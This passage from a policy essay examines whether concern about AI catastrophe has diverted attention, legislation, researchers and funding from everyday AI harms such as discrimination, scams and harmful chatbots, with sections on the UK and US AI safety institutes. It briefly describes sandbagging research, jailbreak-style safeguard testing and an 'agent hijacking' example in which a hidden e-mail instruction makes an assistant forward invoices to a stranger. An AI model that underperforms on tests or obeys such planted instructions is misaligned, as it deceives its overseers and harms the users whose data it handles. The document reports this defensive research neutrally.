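| Impact of everyday harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The effects in bold were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe, and perhaps also everyday harms. The only result that supports the distraction argument came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of everyday harms 0.42 points lower, just short of statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The June experiment didn't reproduce this. Its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

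In June, participants considered everyday harms much more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the two about equal in impact if they happened. This is odd, since an existential catastrophe could kill everyone, and participants may not have thought hard about the numbers.

The experiments also leave out the competition that critics have in mind. Participants could read about extinction without giving up an article about biased software, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it. Hoes and Gilardi also mainly measured something closer to worry than to attention, and one can change without the other. In the pandemic study by Sisco and colleagues, attention to climate change fell while worry about it held steady.

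In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems, a more careful claim than the paper's title makes. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, not about what institutions put on their agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around well-documented harms.

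Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, has given up both versions of the argument. When the paper appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought advocates for the two causes had often helped each other in policy debates, despite being reluctant to work together. One of his examples was President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

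### Searches, followers and the politics of 2023

Interest in AI catastrophe jumped suddenly in the spring of 2023, so it should be possible to see whether interest in other harms fell. Of 14 topics, people and organizations associated with everyday harms, 11 drew more Google search interest after that spring than between ChatGPT's release and the jump. But ChatGPT may have raised interest in all of them, regardless of any effect from the talk of extinction.

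A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022 tries to separate the two influences:

**interest in a topic = a + b × interest in AI catastrophe + c × interest in AI generally + other causes**

Here b is the effect of interest in catastrophe. The model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that can affect both of the other kinds of interest. It measures interest in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for each term usually vary.

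A rise of one standard deviation in searches about catastrophe reduced searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations (b = −0.3) and increased searches about the Algorithmic Justice League by the same amount (b = +0.3). These effects are fairly small, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations takes a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. Searches for "AI ethics" also fell a little, while searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose somewhat. For the other ten topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

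The assumption that nothing else affects both kinds of interest is surely wrong. If a Senate hearing covers extinction and bias, people may search for both even though neither interest caused the other. The model also estimates that interest in catastrophe slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on catastrophic risk. That is hard to believe, so the other small effects it estimates may also be noise. The search data are evidence against a collapse of interest in everyday harms, but they don't show much beyond that.

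On Twitter, critics concerned with everyday harms gained followers at least as fast during and after that spring as before. Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender all had sudden jumps in followers. Journalists may have made these critics better known by seeking out people who disagreed with the extinction warnings. But someone who follows Bender because she calls such warnings hype may never read about everyday harms, such as those from hiring software.

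The policy record from 2023 is mixed. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, gives the critics more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that national governments and existing international processes were better suited to dealing with everyday harms.

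Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, where people expect to discuss global warming and not habitat loss. That is a reasonable defense of the agenda, but officials who were preparing for the AI summit couldn't spend that time on everyday harms.

### What the news covered

News coverage of AI became more alarming after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language about danger, such as warnings and mentions of risk, in 44.8% of articles after the release, up from 37.7% before. Many of the later articles mentioned "AI risks" without explaining which ones.

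Existential risk was a small part of the news coverage studied in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). It ranked fifth of six kinds of risk, behind harms to society, legal rights, people's thinking and the safety of online content, and ahead of only environmental risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focused more than researchers did on tangible harms to society, such as misinformation.

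These figures don't show whether stories about extinction replaced stories about bias. But if catastrophe is such a small part of the coverage, it probably hasn't replaced much of the rest. The vague talk of "AI risks" may be a bigger problem, because an article that makes readers afraid of AI in general gives them no particular law to ask for.

### What legislatures did

Laws are a better test than headlines because they require hearings, staff time and votes. If work on catastrophic risk kept legislators from dealing with present harms, the effect should be visible in California, where a prominent campaign for a catastrophic-risk law continued after Governor Newsom's veto in 2024.

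In 2025 California enacted laws on both catastrophic risks and present harms. SB 53, which set up the channel for reporting critical safety incidents, also requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to adopt safety frameworks and assess critical risks. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), operators must remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and publish a plan for dealing with self-harm. Different senators sponsored the two laws, so neither senator had to choose between them.

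New York also passed a frontier law and a chatbot law that year. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* calls the two states' frontier laws "headline-grabbing", but legislators spent most of their effort on other AI issues. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025*, 2.9% of the state AI bills it tracked were about frontier or foundation models, compared with 9.6% about employment and 11.7% about automated decisions and other high-risk uses.

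The pattern continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by July 1, slightly fewer than the 121 at the same point in 2025. Fourteen of the new laws were about companion chatbots or similar products. Only Illinois passed a full frontier AI law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier companies but didn't require the companies to assess risks or report incidents.

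California passed more laws on everyday harms that September. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) describes a package of child-protection laws. The package included limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

However, many critics in 2023 had emphasized discrimination, not children's use of chatbots, and Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 that would have made companies assess and manage the risk of discrimination by their AI systems. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a much weaker one based mainly on notice and disclosure.

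Talk of catastrophe doesn't seem to have caused this collapse, since Colorado didn't pass a frontier law instead. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that lobbies for startups, attributes the change to sustained legal and political pressure. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against the original law, and a court had paused its enforcement. New York already had a frontier law when its Senate passed a broad bill against AI discrimination in June 2026 and sent it to the Assembly.

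President Trump had also ordered a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. His order named child safety and data centers among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states, and state legislators were very active on both. Babwah Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway, but that the order may have influenced which laws passed. Whatever their views on extinction risk, legislators who wanted to avoid conflict with the federal government had good reason to regulate chatbots rather than discrimination.

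Nobody can know how many discrimination laws states would have passed if the public had never heard about AI catastrophe. The critics may also have prevented some of the distraction they feared. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. If other legislators heeded similar warnings, their laws would show little sign of distraction even if the danger of distraction had been real.

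### Could everyday harms build support for rules on catastrophe?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe now want to talk about it less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that concern about jobs and children could make AI a more important political issue, and that voters would then demand rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This format forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important.

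Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Results varied both among messages about catastrophe and among messages about everyday harms. Messages about one catastrophic risk, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. People often chose messages about inequality as the least persuasive. Many AI ethics groups work on issues close to inequality, so they may have trouble getting public attention even if nobody mentions extinction. This fits the laws of 2026, in which child safety did much better than discrimination.

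Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search figures usually show interest relative to its peak, so a large spike can make earlier interest look negligible. But the timing suggests that the deaths of teenagers led more people to look up regulation than warnings of extinction did.

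The researchers come from advocacy organizations and were looking for messages that would mobilize the public. Their test shows which messages people find compelling, but not whether someone worried about jobs will support a law on frontier models. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

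So far, state laws offer little evidence that support for one kind of rule leads to the other. By July 2026, eight states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers had passed chatbot laws that year, but the only states with full frontier laws were California, New York and Illinois, all governed by Democrats. Concern about children may yet help pass frontier laws. It could also make them harder to pass, if legislators who voted for chatbot laws tell worried parents that they have already dealt with AI.

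## Do the two kinds of AI work compete for people and research methods?

Catastrophic-risk organizations may be hiring people who would otherwise work on everyday harms. A good test would follow several hundred engineers who either got offers from those organizations or narrowly missed out, and compare how many in each group ended up testing hiring software or blocking scams. Nobody seems to have published such a study as of 2026. The available evidence is mostly rough headcounts, training programs' reports on their own graduates, and counts of research papers.

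According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics complain that the catastrophic-risk side has been better at recruiting college students and at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some people on the catastrophic-risk side deny any imbalance.

### Where the people come from

By rough estimates, about 400 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, including about 600 in technical research. Such counts depend heavily on how the field is defined. ETO's *AI safety* uses a broad definition and counts 11,829 articles with at least one American author between 2019 and 2024. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses a narrow one and finds only 2,182 safety papers from all countries at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025.

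Even 1,100 people are a tiny fraction of the world's software engineers. But groups that work on everyday harms can be very small, and one with three employees would lose a third of its staff if one person left.

The catastrophic-risk field doesn't seem to be short of beginners. MATS, a research training program, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. Hiring managers say the shortage is of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying hard to enter the field from other industries, which suggests that years of work elsewhere don't guarantee a job. Any serious competition with everyday-harm work is probably over the few people who have already run a testing team, not over new graduates.

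For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine training programs. Only 12.4% had attended another AI safety fellowship beforehand, so the programs mostly recruited people from outside the usual path. Most of those now working in AI safety were at nonprofits, and about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay warns that he produced the job figures quickly, partly with AI tools. The job figures also don't show what people did before, which matters because recruiting physics students has a very different effect from recruiting fraud investigators.

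MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni is less help on where people went, because its categories must overlap. It lists 94% of the latest cohort at AI safety organizations and 100% at leading AI companies. Thirty-two alumni credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the supply of capable people, but a stronger résumé or a reference may only help one applicant get a job instead of another.

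Some graduates go into government. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists Joseph Bloom, who leads the model transparency team at UK AISI, among the program's alumni.

Funders spend a lot to bring people into the field. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the 12-week program offers each fellow $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Manifund reports that BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Halcyon Futures, which starts new organizations, offers up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career changes.

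This money clearly enlarges the catastrophic-risk workforce, but its effect on other AI safety work depends on which jobs the recipients leave. An engineer who leaves online advertising doesn't make victims of AI fraud worse off, but if she was running a bank's fraud team, the bank has to replace her without help from a training grant.

Recruiting laid-off workers doesn't take staff from other employers. In *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, a former Google employee describes publishing a "Plea to the Laid-off" in May 2026 that encouraged them to consider AI safety. It led to 27 calls within a day, and BlueDot paid to run it as an advertisement. This shows some interest, but not how many callers found jobs in the field.

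The same reasoning applies to companies' trust-and-safety teams, which remove scams, harassment and sexual images of children. Layoffs reduce general capacity, but they are not in themselves evidence of crowding out. Twitter cut its team as part of much wider cuts after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. If a catastrophic-risk institute later hired someone Twitter had laid off, it did not take that person from Twitter, but it may still have outbid another company's trust-and-safety team. Data on where laid-off staff went next would help show how often that happens.

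### Who writes papers with whom

The evidence about established researchers is better. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, two computer scientists collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

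They then mapped which authors had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Their main measure of separation was homophily, the tendency to work with one's own kind:

**homophily = (S + E) / (S + E + C)**

Here S is the number of collaborations between two safety authors, E the number between two ethics authors, and C the number across the two fields. The result was 83.1%, compared with about 50% if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. The separation looks milder when only safety authors are considered, since about a quarter of their collaborations were with ethics authors.

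Part of the separation comes from the definitions. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have a co-author who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Every collaboration between the fields therefore includes at least one author who has used both sets of terms. Such authors made up 51% of the 4,564 on the map, and the calculation must have assigned them to one side or the other.

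The study also suggests that a handful of people connect the two fields, but most of this result has little to do with safety and ethics, because very prolific authors connect almost any two groups of scientists. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowered the figure only to 52.9%. A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five steps connected only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

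The two groups seldom write together, so they probably don't often compete for the same established researchers. This separation can also slow the spread of useful techniques between them, because people tend to learn methods from their colleagues. The map can't show whether the fields compete for students, because most students choose a field before they have published anything.

Growth in safety papers hasn't reduced the number of ethics papers. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years, growing faster than the conferences as a whole. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, behind safety at 6.4%. Some of the people who wrote safety papers might otherwise have written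 about fairness, so ethics could have grown faster still.

### Methods that could serve both

Of the 2,182 safety papers, Silva counts only 28 in the categories specifically about catastrophe: keeping control of AI systems, deceptive models, tests of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability, adversarial testing, or training models to behave as their developers intend, all of which could also help with everyday harms.

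The kinds of evidence differ more than the topics suggest.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's inner workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva's definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, which accounts for some of the gap. Even so, hardly any safety papers examine what happened to a person who used an AI system.

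Interpretability researchers look for a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to some concept, then strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model's answers change. Someone worried about bioweapons can use this to check whether a model can give better answers about making a virus than it gave in a test. Bloom's team at UK AISI has worked on detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

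The same procedure can reveal discrimination. Suppose a model rates job applicants, and a researcher finds a pattern that tracks whether the applicant is a woman. If suppressing the pattern changes the ratings, the model was using the applicant's sex. If they don't change, the model may still be marking women down for career breaks or attending a women's college. To find out, the researcher needs realistic applications, information about how the employer uses the ratings, and a lawyer's advice on which differences are illegal.

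A rejected applicant needs an explanation she can use to challenge the decision, and a diagram of a model's internal activity won't help her much with that. Silva found 761 safety papers on interpretability but only 31 ethics papers mainly about explanations for the people a decision affects.

In adversarial testing, testers act as malicious users and try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. If they ask for instructions for a nerve agent, one success in 10,000 attempts is a serious problem, and a chemist can judge whether the instructions would work.

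A model's discrimination rarely shows up in a single answer. A tester might submit the same 1,000 résumés twice, once with men's names and once with women's, and find that the model recommends 300 of the men and 260 of the women. Any one rejection could be reasonable, so the evidence is the gap between the totals. The tester can reuse software that sends prompts and records replies, such as tools some governments have released, but must write new prompts and score the replies differently.

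Harmful advice is harder to test for because the victim usually isn't attacking the model. A lonely 15-year-old may talk to a chatbot every night for two months, and the damage may come from hundreds of sympathetic replies that would each pass a safety test. Testers would need long conversations, psychologists to judge them and, ideally, studies of real users. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a technical researcher as saying that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output".

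Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. In all the disciplines they compared, researchers wanted to do more studies of people than they were doing. They named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee gave up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least. Since Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, technical researchers elsewhere may be even less inclined to collaborate.

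So an everyday-harms group can get the technical part of either method cheaply, but it still has to pay for most of the work with people. Funding more interpretability research won't provide that work.

### Should "AI safety" mean only catastrophe?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe excludes useful people. If a minister asks for safety experts, a specialist in discrimination won't get an invitation, even though they may know a lot about filtering training data, which helps against both kinds of harm. The definition could also mean that when two teams run the same experiment on a current model, only the team that mentions future catastrophes counts as doing safety research.

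They would include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and set priorities by how much harm each project is likely to prevent. They would also have AI companies merge their ethics and safety teams. They respond to the worry that catastrophic risk would then get less attention by saying that it would still come first if work on it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

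Defenders of a narrower field can answer that specialization is efficient. A virologist who tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen has spent years learning things that are useless for auditing a hiring tool. This supports keeping some teams separate, but it gives little reason to exclude either kind of expert from advising ministers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal also has a practical problem. Ranking projects by the harm they prevent requires agreement on how likely a catastrophe is, which is what the two sides disagree about. A merged team with a single budget would argue about this every year, and the losing side's work could be cut. Separate budgets at least protect the smaller field. Merging the fields could therefore cause the crowding out that critics want to prevent.

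But complete separation also has drawbacks. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They accept that a clean division of labor can keep both causes visible, but warn that the two fields miss problems on the boundary between them and reinvent each other's ideas.

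Hate-speech filters are an example of a problem on that boundary. Silva cites studies that found that these filters, and training meant to make models less toxic, can harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Developers may count a filter as a success because it blocks more abuse, while the harm to people whose ordinary posts it blocks is reported only in another field's papers. Specialists can keep working separately, but someone has to test the filter on the way its users actually talk before a company releases it.

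## Have AI safety institutes helped governments deal with everyday harms?

A government that wants to know how a hate-speech filter treats minorities needs people who can test AI models. More than a hundred people with such skills work at UK AISI, which the British government founded in 2023 largely out of concern about extreme risks. They can help protect people from discrimination, fraud or unsafe chatbots only if ministers let them study those problems and someone with the power to act uses their findings.

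### How bias left the British institute's remit

The UK AI Safety Institute's original remit was broad. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, acknowledges that some risks of advanced AI were already harming people. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias in an AI system a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had asked the institute to examine subjects such as the manipulation of public opinion and bias in AI used by the emergency services.

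Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He told MPs that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", as Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records. That was only partly true, because security had always come first but bias had been a secondary subject until then. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

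Neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor the department's work on AI assurance was a substitute for a research institute. The challenge opened in October 2023 as a competition offering a handful of projects up to £400,000 in total. AI assurance means checking AI systems and vouching for them to buyers, much as an accountant audits a company's books. In September 2025 the department published a plan to expand the private assurance industry and promised an £11 million innovation fund. These measures may produce better audits for companies that want them, but they don't help people whose employers never order an audit.

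The department no longer exists. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the minister for AI moved to a joint post in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. It isn't clear how much of the old department's work on bias continued after the move.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority. He said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the AI Safety Institute, and it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for them. In his letter ten days after the renaming, Kyle named two programs but didn't really address Birtwistle's concerns.

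The AI Now Institute objected for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was mainly worried about military uses of AI. She feared that superficial testing in the name of security could lead to flawed systems being declared safe, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

Her point about independence also applies to everyday harms. UK AISI depends on companies' permission to test unreleased models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, notes that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. If the institute's researchers found that a popular chatbot was encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, they might hesitate to publish for fear that the company would withhold its next model. UK AISI isn't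 known to have held back findings for this reason, but a regulator that could demand access wouldn't have the same incentive to do so.

### What UK AISI does about everyday harms

The renamed institute kept watching societal risks, contrary to what Meyer wrote at the time. Kyle had already set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

The AI Security Institute also has a Societal Resilience team, which started with four priorities: emotional dependence on AI, fraud and crime, instability in financial markets, and overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid. The first two are everyday harms, while a failed energy grid could be a catastrophe. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists harms that have already occurred, including more convincing scams, sexual images made without consent, and chatbots that have influenced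 young people toward self-harm.

The team studies who is using AI and for what, which groups are most at risk, and which remedies work. Its best-known result, published in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, comes from a survey of about 2,000 British adults. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and about one in 25 did so every day.

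A third of adults is roughly 18 million people, though the survey doesn't show that any of them came to harm. A regulator deciding whether to assign staff to companion chatbots needs to know whether the chatbots have millions of users or a few thousand. Few regulators would have paid for such a survey before they had a case to investigate.

The UK's AI Security Institute also funds outside research. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications. One studies how AI can work out someone's location from a photograph, which would help stalkers. Others look at the privacy risks of AI in wearable devices, the safe use of language models in clinics, and training for union members on the risks of AI at work. Several, such as a study of how AI agents compete and cooperate in games, have little to do with everyday harms.

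These grants total at most £4 million, or about 6% of the institute's regular annual budget. The program also began before the renaming, so it is weaker evidence of the new institute's priorities than the Societal Resilience team is. None of the 20 project titles mentions bias or discrimination.

Some of the security work may help ordinary people indirectly. UK AISI's researchers test models' safeguards by looking for ways around them, and Computer Weekly quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on working with developers to fix weaknesses before a model is in wide use. Suppose a researcher testing whether a model will help with biological weapons finds a prompt that makes it ignore all its rules. If the developer fixes that weakness, scammers can't use it either, but if the developer only adds a filter for questions about viruses, the prompt will still work for scams.

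Discrimination is the obvious gap, partly because of Kyle's instruction and partly because the Societal Resilience team concentrates on harms from frontier AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives examples of AI harming people's rights in Britain, including sexual deepfakes of women and girls, face recognition in public places, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. Only the deepfakes clearly depend on recent generative models. A prison can profile inmates with a simple statistical model, which UK AISI wouldn't consider frontier AI, so the institute might have paid such profiling little attention even if bias had stayed in its remit.

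### Money for the institute and for regulators

In February 2024 the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced a £10 million fund to help existing regulators deal with AI, and put the government's investment in the institute at £100 million. That May the Commons science committee called the regulators' fund "clearly insufficient", according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* (2024). The committee's chairman, Greg Clark, was comparing regulators with the companies they oversee, not with the institute.

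The ratio of ten to one is a little unfair to the government because it leaves out other funding. The February announcement also included £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy AI and £2 million for research on responsible AI in areas such as policing and education. Regulators can also use their ordinary budgets. Even so, £10 million is a small sum to divide among regulators. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 in Britain with duties related to AI, and an equal split would have given each less than £800,000.

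Since then the institute's funding has grown a great deal.

| British spending on AI | Amount |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, initial investment (by February 2024) | £100 million |
| Fund for existing regulators (February 2024) | £10 million |
| UK AISI, regular budget | £66 million a year |
| UK AISI, additional money (October 2026) | £120 million |
| AI biosecurity program, including a new laboratory (October 2026) | £165 million |
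| Work on how AI will change jobs (October 2026) | £10 million a year |

The regular budget is the AI Security Institute's own figure, and the three newest items come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the additional £120 million is spread over three years, the institute will have about £106 million a year. Even on its regular budget, it spends as much in about two months as the regulators' whole 2024 fund.

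The October package also includes two cybersecurity programs worth £130 million, bringing its four security measures to £415 million. None of the four is a fund for the regulators. The clearest example of spending on an everyday concern is the work on jobs, at £10 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, the kind of partnership that worried Khlaaf.

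There doesn't seem to be a newer total for what regulators spend on AI, but they have continued to complain about funding. Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks of AI* reports that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, said it needed extra money to apply the government's AI principles and had received none. In February 2026 the EHRC, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to Computer Weekly's account of the hearing, dealing with AI's harms to human rights will take more funding and closer cooperation among regulators.

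None of this proves that the institute took money from the regulators. Ofcom and the data protection regulator get most of their income from fees paid by the organizations they oversee, so the Treasury can't easily divert it to UK AISI. The EHRC depends on the government for money, so it is more exposed, but nobody has shown that ministers would have given it more without the institute.

The regulators also have problems besides money. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators. It wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. A worker wrongly flagged for discipline by software needs someone who can make the employer explain the decision, and UK AISI couldn't do that even with a much larger budget.

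### Who can use Inspect?

The institute's most reusable product is probably Inspect, the free software that the Inspect Evals library runs on. To test a model with Inspect, a user supplies a set of prompts, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and records every exchange.

Suppose a local consumer protection office wants to know which of five chatbots will help write fake text messages from a bank. An officer writes 300 requests, some blunt and some disguised as homework or fiction. She uses a second AI model to rate whether each reply would be usable in a scam, and reads a sample to check its ratings. When one of the companies updates its chatbot, she can rerun the test in an afternoon. Without Inspect, someone would have to write and maintain code to connect to the five companies' models.

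An official who uses Inspect to test whether a model will write scam messages doesn't have to program the test herself. She still has to know what real scam messages look like and decide how persuasive a reply must be to count as a failure. An office with no technical staff might not be able to install the software.

UK AISI's researchers have done some of this work for others, helping to create AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks that covers fraud and harassment as well as cybercrime. AVID, the group that added two bias tests to the library, is the best-documented outside user concerned with everyday harms. Anyone can download the software without telling the institute, so there may be many more such users, and it is hard to know whether any of Britain's 13 regulators uses it.

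### What happened to the American institute

The American institute has had far less money and much more upheaval. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

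The US center for AI safety gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It has no permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

Everyday harms were not among the center's priorities even before the recent trouble. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as helping the American economy adopt AI, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI systems secure. Other parts of NIST had more to offer victims of ordinary crimes. One team was developing a way to test deepfake detectors so that forensic examiners could rely on them in court.

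But some of the center's security work was useful to almost anyone. Its staff studied "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a customer's e-mail might contain a hidden instruction for a company's AI assistant to forward the last hundred invoices to a stranger. The staff built a replica of a Google office suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They attacked AI agents working inside it, published their first results in January 2025, and released their improved test code for others to use. A hospital could run such tests before letting an assistant read patients' messages.

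On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings about leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that the report relied on several people familiar with the matter. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security. According to a letter from Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) to two White House officials, the order told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

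Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. By November the center still wasn't publishing, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. It is well established that the center stopped publishing, but only anonymous sources have described the order to stop.

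The administration has been just as secretive about its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It finalized the framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over key documents.

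### How secrecy closes a shared asset

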